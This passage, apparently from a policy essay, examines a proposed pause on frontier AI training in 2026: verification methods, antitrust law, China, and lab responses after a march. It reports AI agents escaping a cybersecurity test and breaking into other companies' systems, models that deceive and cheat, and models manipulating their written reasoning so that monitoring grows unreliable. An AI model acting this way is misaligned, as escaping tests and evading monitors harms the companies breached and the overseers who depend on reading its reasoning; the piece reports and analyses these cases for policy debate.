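| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Works now, down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them |
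| Sales and ownership records | Who owns the chips | Works now for roughly three-quarters of AI chips |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether they are running | Works now, if the owner lets inspectors in |
| Slow connections between chips | That chips can run models but not train them | Feasible with 2025 training methods; better ones could defeat it |
| Repeating declared work | That an operator's account of its work is true | Pilot projects |
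| Secure monitoring built into chips | What chips are doing, checked from a distance | Years away |

Data centres are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such a site could fit on about 2,000 square metres but would need a row of cooling towers, which looks strange on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles what a hospital or supermarket has on its roof, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

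Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Deliberate concealment makes the job harder. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for. That is enough for ten clusters the size of the one in the calculation above, though the chips presumably have many owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end of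 that range would be difficult to hide.

This gap matters more for the treaty than for the marchers' demand. The major labs train their best models in large data centres that are visible by satellite and covered in the press. To check whether Google had paused, OpenAI would mostly need to find out what was happening inside data centres whose locations it already knew.

### Finding out what they are doing

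Switching off every chip would be the surest proof that nobody was training a model, but it would also shut down the services people use, which the pause is supposed to leave alone. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) therefore look for ways to check for training while permitted work continues. An inspector could first exclude sites whose chips are too few or too weak to matter. For the other sites, Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating part of the declared work, or using general measurements to infer whether the chips are training a model or running one.

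One of these methods is to repeat the work. The lab logs what its chips have done, and a checker picks entries at random, reruns the calculations on a trusted machine and compares the results. Suppose 5% of the entries are false because the lab was secretly training. If the checker repeats 14 entries, the chance of picking at least one false one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, which would have been just enough to deter cheating in the earlier example of two labs. With 60 entries, the chance is about 95%.

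A dishonest lab could simply leave its secret training out of the log. The checker therefore also needs an independent measure of how busy the chips are, such as their power use or the data passing between them, and has to be sure the lab hasn't tampered with the instruments.

Engineers have started to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines repeated calculations with taps on the network cables of a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo makes this equipment, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic, but an adversarial test with published failures is the right kind of evidence. So far these pilots cover only racks, but a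 frontier lab would have to instrument whole data centres.

The most convenient way to check a pause would be to use chips that securely report what they are doing, without an inspector on site. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that a version able to withstand attacks by a capable government would take two to five years to develop. Weaker versions might take only months. Owners would then have to modify existing chips, which Scher and colleagues hope would take one or two years, or wait perhaps four years for new ones. Counted from their November 2025 draft, these estimates put dependable remote monitoring between late 2028 and late 2032 if the modifications work.

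A pause that started sooner would have to rely on people and cameras, or on switching off whatever they couldn't check. This seems workable for a handful of labs. They probably wouldn't let a rival's engineers into their data centres, but they could admit an independent inspector who reported only whether training had stopped. It would be much harder between governments. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by drawing on past cooperation between the two countries.

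None of these methods would reveal whether researchers were still inventing better algorithms, which a small group can do with ordinary computers. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, reviews of training code and whistleblowers, whom the draft offers asylum. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project, but they concede that a project with only a few researchers might go unnoticed.

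### Would a pause backfire?

Critics have argued since 2023 that a pause would make AI more dangerous, partly because chips would accumulate. If labs stop training but factories keep producing better hardware, the labs will have far more computing power when the pause ends, and the next model could be much more capable than the last one. People would then have less opportunity to notice and correct problems than if progress had been gradual.

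The size of the leap depends on how long the pause lasts. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If data centres kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, the first training run afterwards could use 16 to 25 times as much compute as the last one before it. Without the pause, the labs would have reached that size in stages and could have studied the models in between. A jump that large is close to a worst case, because a lab that isn't allowed to train has less reason to buy chips. A pause as short as the two-week one OpenAI announced in August (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) would hardly cause this problem.

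The draft agreement deals with stockpiling quite well. It would let the coalition limit how many AI chips factories make each year, and it would ban research into more efficient ones. The marchers' pledge has nothing comparable. The labs could fix much of this by agreeing to restart in steps, for example by making each new training run at most twice as large as the last until outsiders had tested the result.

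The critics also expect alignment research to suffer, because researchers learn by trying ideas on real models and would have only the existing ones during a pause. They say that before capable language models arrived in 2020, the field spent its time on theory that mostly came to nothing. Their criticism is somewhat stronger because MIRI, which is proposing a halt, led much of that work and has since admitted that it failed.

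But in 2023 the critics were imagining researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to study. In a pause that began in 2026, researchers would have much stronger models to study and could use them to run experiments. They don't yet understand these models, so they would be unlikely to run out of work in a year or two. They might run out in a pause of decades, since the most worrying behaviour may appear only in systems that nobody has built.

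Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if alignment research needs ever more powerful models, people have to build the dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe. They doubt that early human-level AI could be trusted to solve the alignment problem, or could solve it quickly. Altman and Pachocki are betting that AI systems can help solve it. Neither side has strong evidence about systems that don't exist yet, but an unnecessary year-long pause would do little harm compared with what carrying on could do if Scher and colleagues are right.

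Under the treaty, safety researchers could use only approved training techniques above 10²² FLOP, so they would need permission to test a new way of making a model safer above that threshold. The critics predicted that requiring government approval would slow safety work in this way. The pledge would avoid this problem because it leaves alignment research to the labs.

The remaining worry is that careful developers would stop while careless ones carried on. Researchers who disliked the pause could move to countries or companies that ignored it. The treaty PauseAI wants and the marchers' condition would both limit this, but smaller developers outside the pledge could continue and would gradually catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if every American and Chinese developer halted, somebody elsewhere might reach the same point in only a couple of years, unless the two governments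 enforced the halt worldwide.

Some critics fear worldwide enforcement more than careless developers, because they think a body strong enough to police AI everywhere could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they think a race is more likely to concentrate power, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. A pause of a year or two among a few companies would need very little of this enforcement and monitoring.

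## Would competition law and rivalry with China allow a joint pause?

Even a short pause among a few companies would be an arrangement between competitors, which could be illegal under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Twelve days before the march, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise it against joining a coordinated pause, even if the labs had worked out how to check on one another.

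### What the Sherman Act forbids

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Two hospitals that share an expensive scanner could defend the arrangement this way, because patients might get a service that neither hospital could afford alone.

A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", which means a court condemns them once it finds they exist, without considering the reasons for them. Price fixing is the familiar example. Agreements to limit output are another, because competitors who all produce less can usually charge more.

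A joint pause looks a lot like a limit on output. Felstead describes it as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a judge accepted that description, the labs would lose before they could cite recursive self-improvement as a reason for the pause. Their lawyers would presumably reply that customers could still buy every model already on sale. That's a decent argument, but chatbot subscribers are also paying for the better model they expect next year.

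The labs could lose under the rule of reason too. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition gives better results, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous for it. The labs would have to make a very similar argument to defend a joint pause.

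Felstead sees some room for a different result, since the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the labs. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the labs would be relying on the size of the danger to distinguish their case.

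Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If ten million subscribers showed that a pause had cost them $2 a month each for a year, their loss would be $240 million and the labs would owe $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever federal officials decide. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court may deter companies even where they would eventually win.

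### Each chief executive promising alone

A lab that pauses on its own doesn't violate section 1, which requires an agreement. Felstead applies this to the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, where developers stop certain work after one of them finds a dangerous capability. He sees little legal concern if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, which the marchers were applying.

Their demand is slightly riskier than this, though. Each chief executive would speak separately and publicly in response to protesters, without signing a joint document. But a promise to stop if the others stop is also addressed to the others. Suppose Altman made it on a Monday, and Amodei and Hassabis repeated it the next day. A plaintiff could call the first statement an offer and the next two acceptances. The companies would answer that all three had responded to the same protest and the same danger, and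 courts generally want more than similar behaviour before they infer an agreement. The plaintiff could cite the word "if" as some of that additional evidence, because each company has said that its decision depends on the others.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI) have already made a version of this argument in court. On September 18, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the alleged deal took shape largely on one day, September 12, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed with him.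 The plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The subscribers say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They object to what they call a shortcut, in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. So even the people suing would let Anthropic pause and ask Congress to make everyone pause, which is a good deal of what the marchers want.

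The lawsuit is good evidence that public statements can get a company sued, but a complaint presents only one side's case, so it isn't evidence that the company would lose. A chief executive who made the marchers' promise would probably be taking a modest legal risk, greater than the risk of saying nothing but much smaller than the risk of signing a contract with a rival.

### The labs agreeing among themselves

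A formal agreement carries the highest risk, because the labs would be promising one another to limit what they supply. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who tests its models and tells it when to pause. That is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, so the arrangement would function much like an agreement between them.

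The terms that make a pause likely to hold also help to prove that an agreement exists. Felstead lists commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for leaving. The marchers' demand is vague, which makes it legally safer but weaker in practice. The best remedies for the problem of who stops first were a promise that takes effect when the last company signs, a common date, and a convener who publishes every name at once. Any of these would also help a lawyer for the subscribers prove an agreement.

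Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay. According to Huamani, he wrote that the government did not need to join the labs' discussions but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The two may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Competitors can probably compare safety tests without much trouble, but agreeing on a date for all of them to stop training is much closer to what the statute was written to prevent.

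The companies run the least antitrust risk when they raise a pause with the government, because American law generally lets competitors lobby together. According to Axios, Altman told reporters in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement. Those White House conversations carried much less antitrust risk than discussing a slowdown privately with Amodei would have.

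### The government ordering or approving a pause

If Congress required developers to stop when their models reached a certain level of capability, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Officials could also approve a pause without ordering one, but some forms of approval would protect the labs much better than others.

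| Form of government action | Who provides it | How well it protects the labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A law requiring a pause | Congress | Very well, since they would be obeying it |
| An antitrust exemption | Congress | Well, for whatever conduct the text covers |
| A business review letter | Justice Department | The department says whether it intends to sue; customers and states still can |
| An advisory opinion | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Much like a review letter, from the other federal antitrust agency |
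| Guidelines on working with competitors | Both agencies | They explain how officials would judge a pause, but judges can disagree |

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which quotes a panel of unnamed antitrust experts on labs that agree to slow down for safety. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could handle such agreements but that guidance would help. One asked for "prompt (!)" responses to requests for review letters, and noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. Another thought a review letter would suit the problem well but wished they had more confidence in today's agencies.

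One of the experts, citing the engineers' case, was more pessimistic. If agencies may allow less competition for the sake of safety, this expert argued, they will have to weigh things they know little about, and other industries will seek the same treatment for their own worthy causes. The expert still preferred guidance to legislation, because officials can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. On this view, guidance could help the labs talk about safety but might not be able to approve a pause. Felstead is a little more hopeful. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and he wants any new guidelines to say when a pause would come under the rule of reason.

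An antitrust exemption faces greater political obstacles than legal ones. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September the idea had prominent opponents. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion, but he runs one of the two agencies that would have to approve a pause.

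Critics of big business were also skeptical. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse", but also offered a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, said in October that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

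These critics suspect the labs of trying to keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable when a company asks for licences and tests that a start-up can't afford, but it fits the marchers' pledge less well. If three companies stopped training and nothing prevented others from starting, newcomers would have a rare chance to catch up. A pause would protect the leaders only if it bound newcomers too. Every company would then keep the rank it held when the pause began, which would suit Anthropic and OpenAI better than a start-up.

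### "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

The most common objection to a slowdown is that the United States would fall behind China. The economist Christian Catalini raised it after the employees' statement in July, as The Next Web reported. David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, made the same argument in August against a federal regulator for AI. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and said it would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

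This objection has some force against a unilateral pause. The spring estimate put DeepSeek two to five months behind, so the best Chinese models seem to trail the leading American ones by months rather than years. If the American labs stopped for a year and a Chinese lab four months behind continued at its old speed, it would catch up after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. It might progress more slowly than that, because it would have no new American releases to learn from, but the American labs would very likely still lose first place.

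The marchers weren't asking for a unilateral pause. Trazzi's July announcement included China in the condition, so no American lab would have to stop if DeepSeek or Alibaba kept training. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes the same reply for the wider movement: "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" It quotes PauseAI's position that China would have to sign any treaty, and Yudkowsky's book, which asks for enough major powers to show they are willing to halt so that no country falls behind by agreeing.

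That answers the objection as Catalini and Sacks state it, but not Samin's objection that the pledge's condition would never be met. The marchers therefore need some reason to think Chinese labs might join.

### What people in China have said

The most detailed Chinese response to the idea is sceptical. Two weeks after Anthropic's essay in June, Fudan University published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers. They agree with Anthropic that a pause would need both the United States and China, but they argue that it won't happen because major states treat rapid progress in AI as a matter of national security and "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". They also expect AI to advance several generations before diplomats could finish negotiating a pause.

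Sacks would agree with much of this, but the Fudan researchers apply it to the Americans. They point out that in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run AI on classified military networks. They also cite press reports that Anthropic had sent engineers to help the National Security Agency use its models in offensive cyber operations. In their view, an American lab is not very persuasive when it asks China to trust its pause while working for American intelligence. They also suspect that Anthropic was trying to improve its reputation before selling shares.

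The researchers work at a university and don't speak for the Chinese government, so this is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. But it shows that Chinese scholars worry that companies with Pentagon contracts would only pretend to stop, just as Americans worry about China. An inspection system that satisfied only Washington wouldn't meet the condition of stopping "credibly".

The Chinese government's own behaviour is mixed. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) describes Chinese cooperation on AI safety, including at the United Nations, alongside a drive to build China's own standards and alliances. In public, China leans towards openness rather than restraint.

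After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's (2026) *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

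None of this limits the training of any model. A country can keep a human in charge of its weapons and still train the next frontier model as fast as possible, and "under human control" could describe either country's present policy. Still, people who want a joint pause had nowhere official to propose one in July, and by December they had at least a dialogue on a closely related subject. A channel for incidents could also be useful, because a government that has to explain why an AI system escaped its developer would give the other side some of the information a pause requires.

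### Open weights and new entrants

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and train it further, whereas a closed model such as ChatGPT is available only through the company that owns it.

This makes "every major lab" a poor description of who would have to stop. If DeepSeek paused tomorrow, thousands of people would still have its latest model on their own machines, and DeepSeek couldn't recall the copies. A start-up in another country could keep improving that model without having trained one from scratch, and could become a major lab during the pause.

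Ferguson has said that the cost of building a competitive model seems to be falling, which he considers good for competition however many labs remain (Broadband Breakfast). The same trend would make a pause harder, because more companies would have to join. The Fudan researchers argue that no arrangement could cover the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source communities working on AI.

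A joint pause couldn't cover every developer, but the marchers don't need it to. Improving a published model costs much less than training one that beats the best in the world, and few organisations own enough chips to do the latter. A pause among those few could last for months before developers outside it mattered much, but a pause of several years would need either newcomers to join or a government to stop them.

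A company that is already large enough to count can also refuse to pause. Most people would include Meta, which trains frontier models. In July, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the call to pace development, though the company's chief scientist signed the employees' statement. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that Zuckerberg argued superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". The marchers did not stop at Meta, but as their demand is worded, Zuckerberg could block the pause as effectively as the Chinese government could.

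### The Trump administration

The US government could remove most of these obstacles, since it can order American labs to stop, protect them from lawsuits and negotiate with Beijing. The administration's policy changed considerably during 2026.

In early June, the White House issued an executive order that recognised the security risks of frontier models but relied on voluntary partnerships with companies. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone for several weeks. The Fudan researchers joked that perhaps Trump and his commerce secretary had read Anthropic's proposal to pause and decided to act on it. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan said the whole effort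 had few rules and little transparency.

These measures limited who could use a finished model and did not restrict training, so they were close to the opposite of what the marchers wanted. But they show that, even before the march, an administration hostile to regulation was willing to interfere with the race by stopping a company, at short notice, from selling its best product.

Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and wondered why the companies wanted regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Within a week he also promised an AI task force and an "AI czar". In October the administration dismissed the labs' request for a broad antitrust exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

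Trump sounded milder in November. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Bloomberg reported that on the 19th he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Trump's condition about China resembles the marchers' own. He would accept limits that let the United States keep its lead, and a pause that China joined and both sides could verify would meet that condition. He has shown no sign of wanting one, and his officials have turned down the antitrust exemption that would make it easier for the labs to arrange a pause themselves. Amodei has since asked for legislation instead, which would avoid the antitrust problem if it passed. Until then, a chief executive who wanted to satisfy the marchers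 at little legal risk could promise to pause under any law that bound every major American lab, ask Congress for that law, and ask the president to raise the matter with Xi.

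## What did the companies and the campaign do after the march?

By December 5, 2026, almost five months after the march, no chief executive had publicly promised to pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. However, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all spoken in favour of some kind of slowdown, OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models for two weeks, and Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next one. They mostly used the word "pacing", which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development and need not involve stopping.

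### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, ten days after the march, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The marchers had warned about this kind of loss of control. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for what the models could do.

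OpenAI paused unilaterally, and in that respect did more than the marchers had asked of any company. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the pause covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, and that OpenAI says it put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The disadvantage was probably small, since the pause lasted only two weeks. Still, the pause shows that a lab can stop alone, at least briefly, without waiting for a treaty.

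OpenAI may also have been obliged to pause under its own safety policies. Nolan reports that they include a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has pledged to halt development until it can build better controls. Several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. The pledge had the same weakness as Anthropic's old scaling policy, because it left the company to judge for itself whether it should stop.

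Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at TheZvi, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that before the break-in he would have opposed making the labs slow down, because the tools for doing it were poor and it was too soon. Afterwards he thought OpenAI might need to halt until it had fixed severe problems with its models, and that Anthropic and others should check whether they needed to do the same.

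In a September essay, Amodei treated the break-in as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is an expert's guess, and the actual damage in July was minimal. He also admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, which makes it harder to read the essay as an attack on a rival.

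### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

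The signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown but didn't ask anyone to begin one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with an outside party's help, if necessary.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatures. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn. Together, these sources give a rough idea of how support varied.

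| Employer | Signatures on July 28 | Staff on LinkedIn | Approximate share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 10% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 10,219 (mostly DeepMind) | 2% |
| Meta | 62 | not in the tally | unknown |
| Others | 18 | not in the tally | unknown |

The shares are approximate, partly because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind and LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record of staff. The difference between Anthropic and the other two is too large for these problems to explain. The total later rose to 1,324, the figure Willison gives.

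Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories, 267 people, stayed anonymous. That suggests Mehta was right to spend so much of his appeal before the march on employees' fear of being noticed. Many more employees signed the letter than can have been at the march, but signing was also easier, since they could do it from a desk, their employers had endorsed the letter, and signing committed them to nothing.

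Amodei signed, along with Anthropic's Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. The senior signatories from Google DeepMind included its chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment. Altman and Hassabis probably did not sign, since neither Nolan nor Mowshowitz names them among the signatories and both would likely have mentioned them. Altman did say that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Mowshowitz considered xAI, by then part of SpaceX, the only conspicuous absence.

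The letter was worded broadly enough that people with very different views on a pause signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, so people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, which is close to the marchers' argument. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third OpenAI employee, who signs as viemccoy, was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause. If the letter had asked companies to make the conditional pledge, Gao could presumably still have signed it, but viemccoy might well have refused.

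Nate Soares, whom Trazzi had lined up to speak at the July march, thought the signatories had softened their message too much. He called the statement decent by the standards of 2024. It opened by saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed", which reminded him of engineers praising the commute over a bridge that some of them expected to collapse. He also doubted that "security measures" would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but defended the vagueness, arguing that a blunter statement would have had fewer and less senior signatories. He also described hostile reactions from the other side. Some people saw any preparation for cooperation as a step towards international tyranny or dismissed the signatories as allies of the campaign against data centres.

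The letter falls short of the marchers' demand because it is a request by employees to a government and contains no promise by a company. Amodei's signature did not commit Anthropic to using verification tools if somebody built them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, but OpenAI spoke only of a need to pace development "at some point in the future". The letter was valuable to the campaign mainly because it asked a government to help create good means of verification. Anthropic had written in June that it expected to slow down or pause if these existed, and its chief executive and more than 500 of his colleagues signed the letter.

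### Pachocki and Amodei in September

On September 6, Pachocki (2026), who leads OpenAI's research, went further in *An Alien Mind* than the letter he had signed. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". This reason for slowing down did not depend on China or any rival.

Pachocki's main technical worry was monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers read these steps for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) reports that he considered this method increasingly unreliable, partly because models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. If the method fails, a lab loses one of its best ways to tell whether it is safe to continue.

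Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, also called *An Alien Mind*, sums up Pachocki's position as a promise that OpenAI would hold back further scaling by itself when necessary, and a plea for other labs and countries to agree on formal safety standards and enforce them, because OpenAI couldn't solve the problem alone. The promise is bolder than the conditional pledge because it doesn't depend on rivals. But OpenAI decides when holding back is necessary, and the promise came from its chief scientist. If Altman had disagreed with him about when to stop, outsiders would have had no written commitment to hold the company to.

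OpenAI's other post that day made a slowdown look less likely. The AI Downside, a site that documents harm from AI, pointed out that the company had boasted that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person did. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, and that some teams had stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with technical problems because agents now did much of that work. OpenAI stressed that people still chose the research priorities and decided whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system. More than half of the tasks that agents completed in four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Even so, the company was speeding up the kind of research that its chief scientist wanted to slow down.

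Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his own call for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed it the same day. This was the first time the heads of all three companies on the route had agreed that the industry should slow down. On its face, this was much of what the marchers wanted.

The essay itself is more limited. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his plan, companies would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law got in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with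 authoritarian ones.

Anthropic unilaterally committed itself to only the first step, and has since started working with such evaluators. I think this is the most useful thing any company did for the marchers' cause after July, although it involves no pause. The demand depends on labs being able to stop "credibly", and an evaluator working inside a lab could tell its rivals whether it had really stopped. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee.

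Amodei also gave a partial answer to Jungpil Hahn's question about what a pause would be for. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been nearly pointless, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers have something to study. He believed that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger.

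In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made AI more dangerous and that nothing about its future was inevitable. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, had recently become profitable and was about to sell shares, while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Even if Amodei was sincere, Karpf didn't want the industry to police itself or Amodei to have so much power over the result. Some of the same criticism applies to the marchers' pledge, because it would leave chief executives to decide among themselves whether the race continues.

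### Speed limits and capability limits

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed plan. In the second part of his essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training it considered too risky.

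Anthropic immediately adopted a weaker version of the speed limit. *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successor, and would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is a real sacrifice, which Anthropic accepted regardless of what its rivals did. Its shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors were apparently not alarmed, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long halt.

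In the same essay, however, Amodei rejected the marchers' idea more clearly than either of the other two chief executives did. He wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that it was possible to build it safely. He added in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

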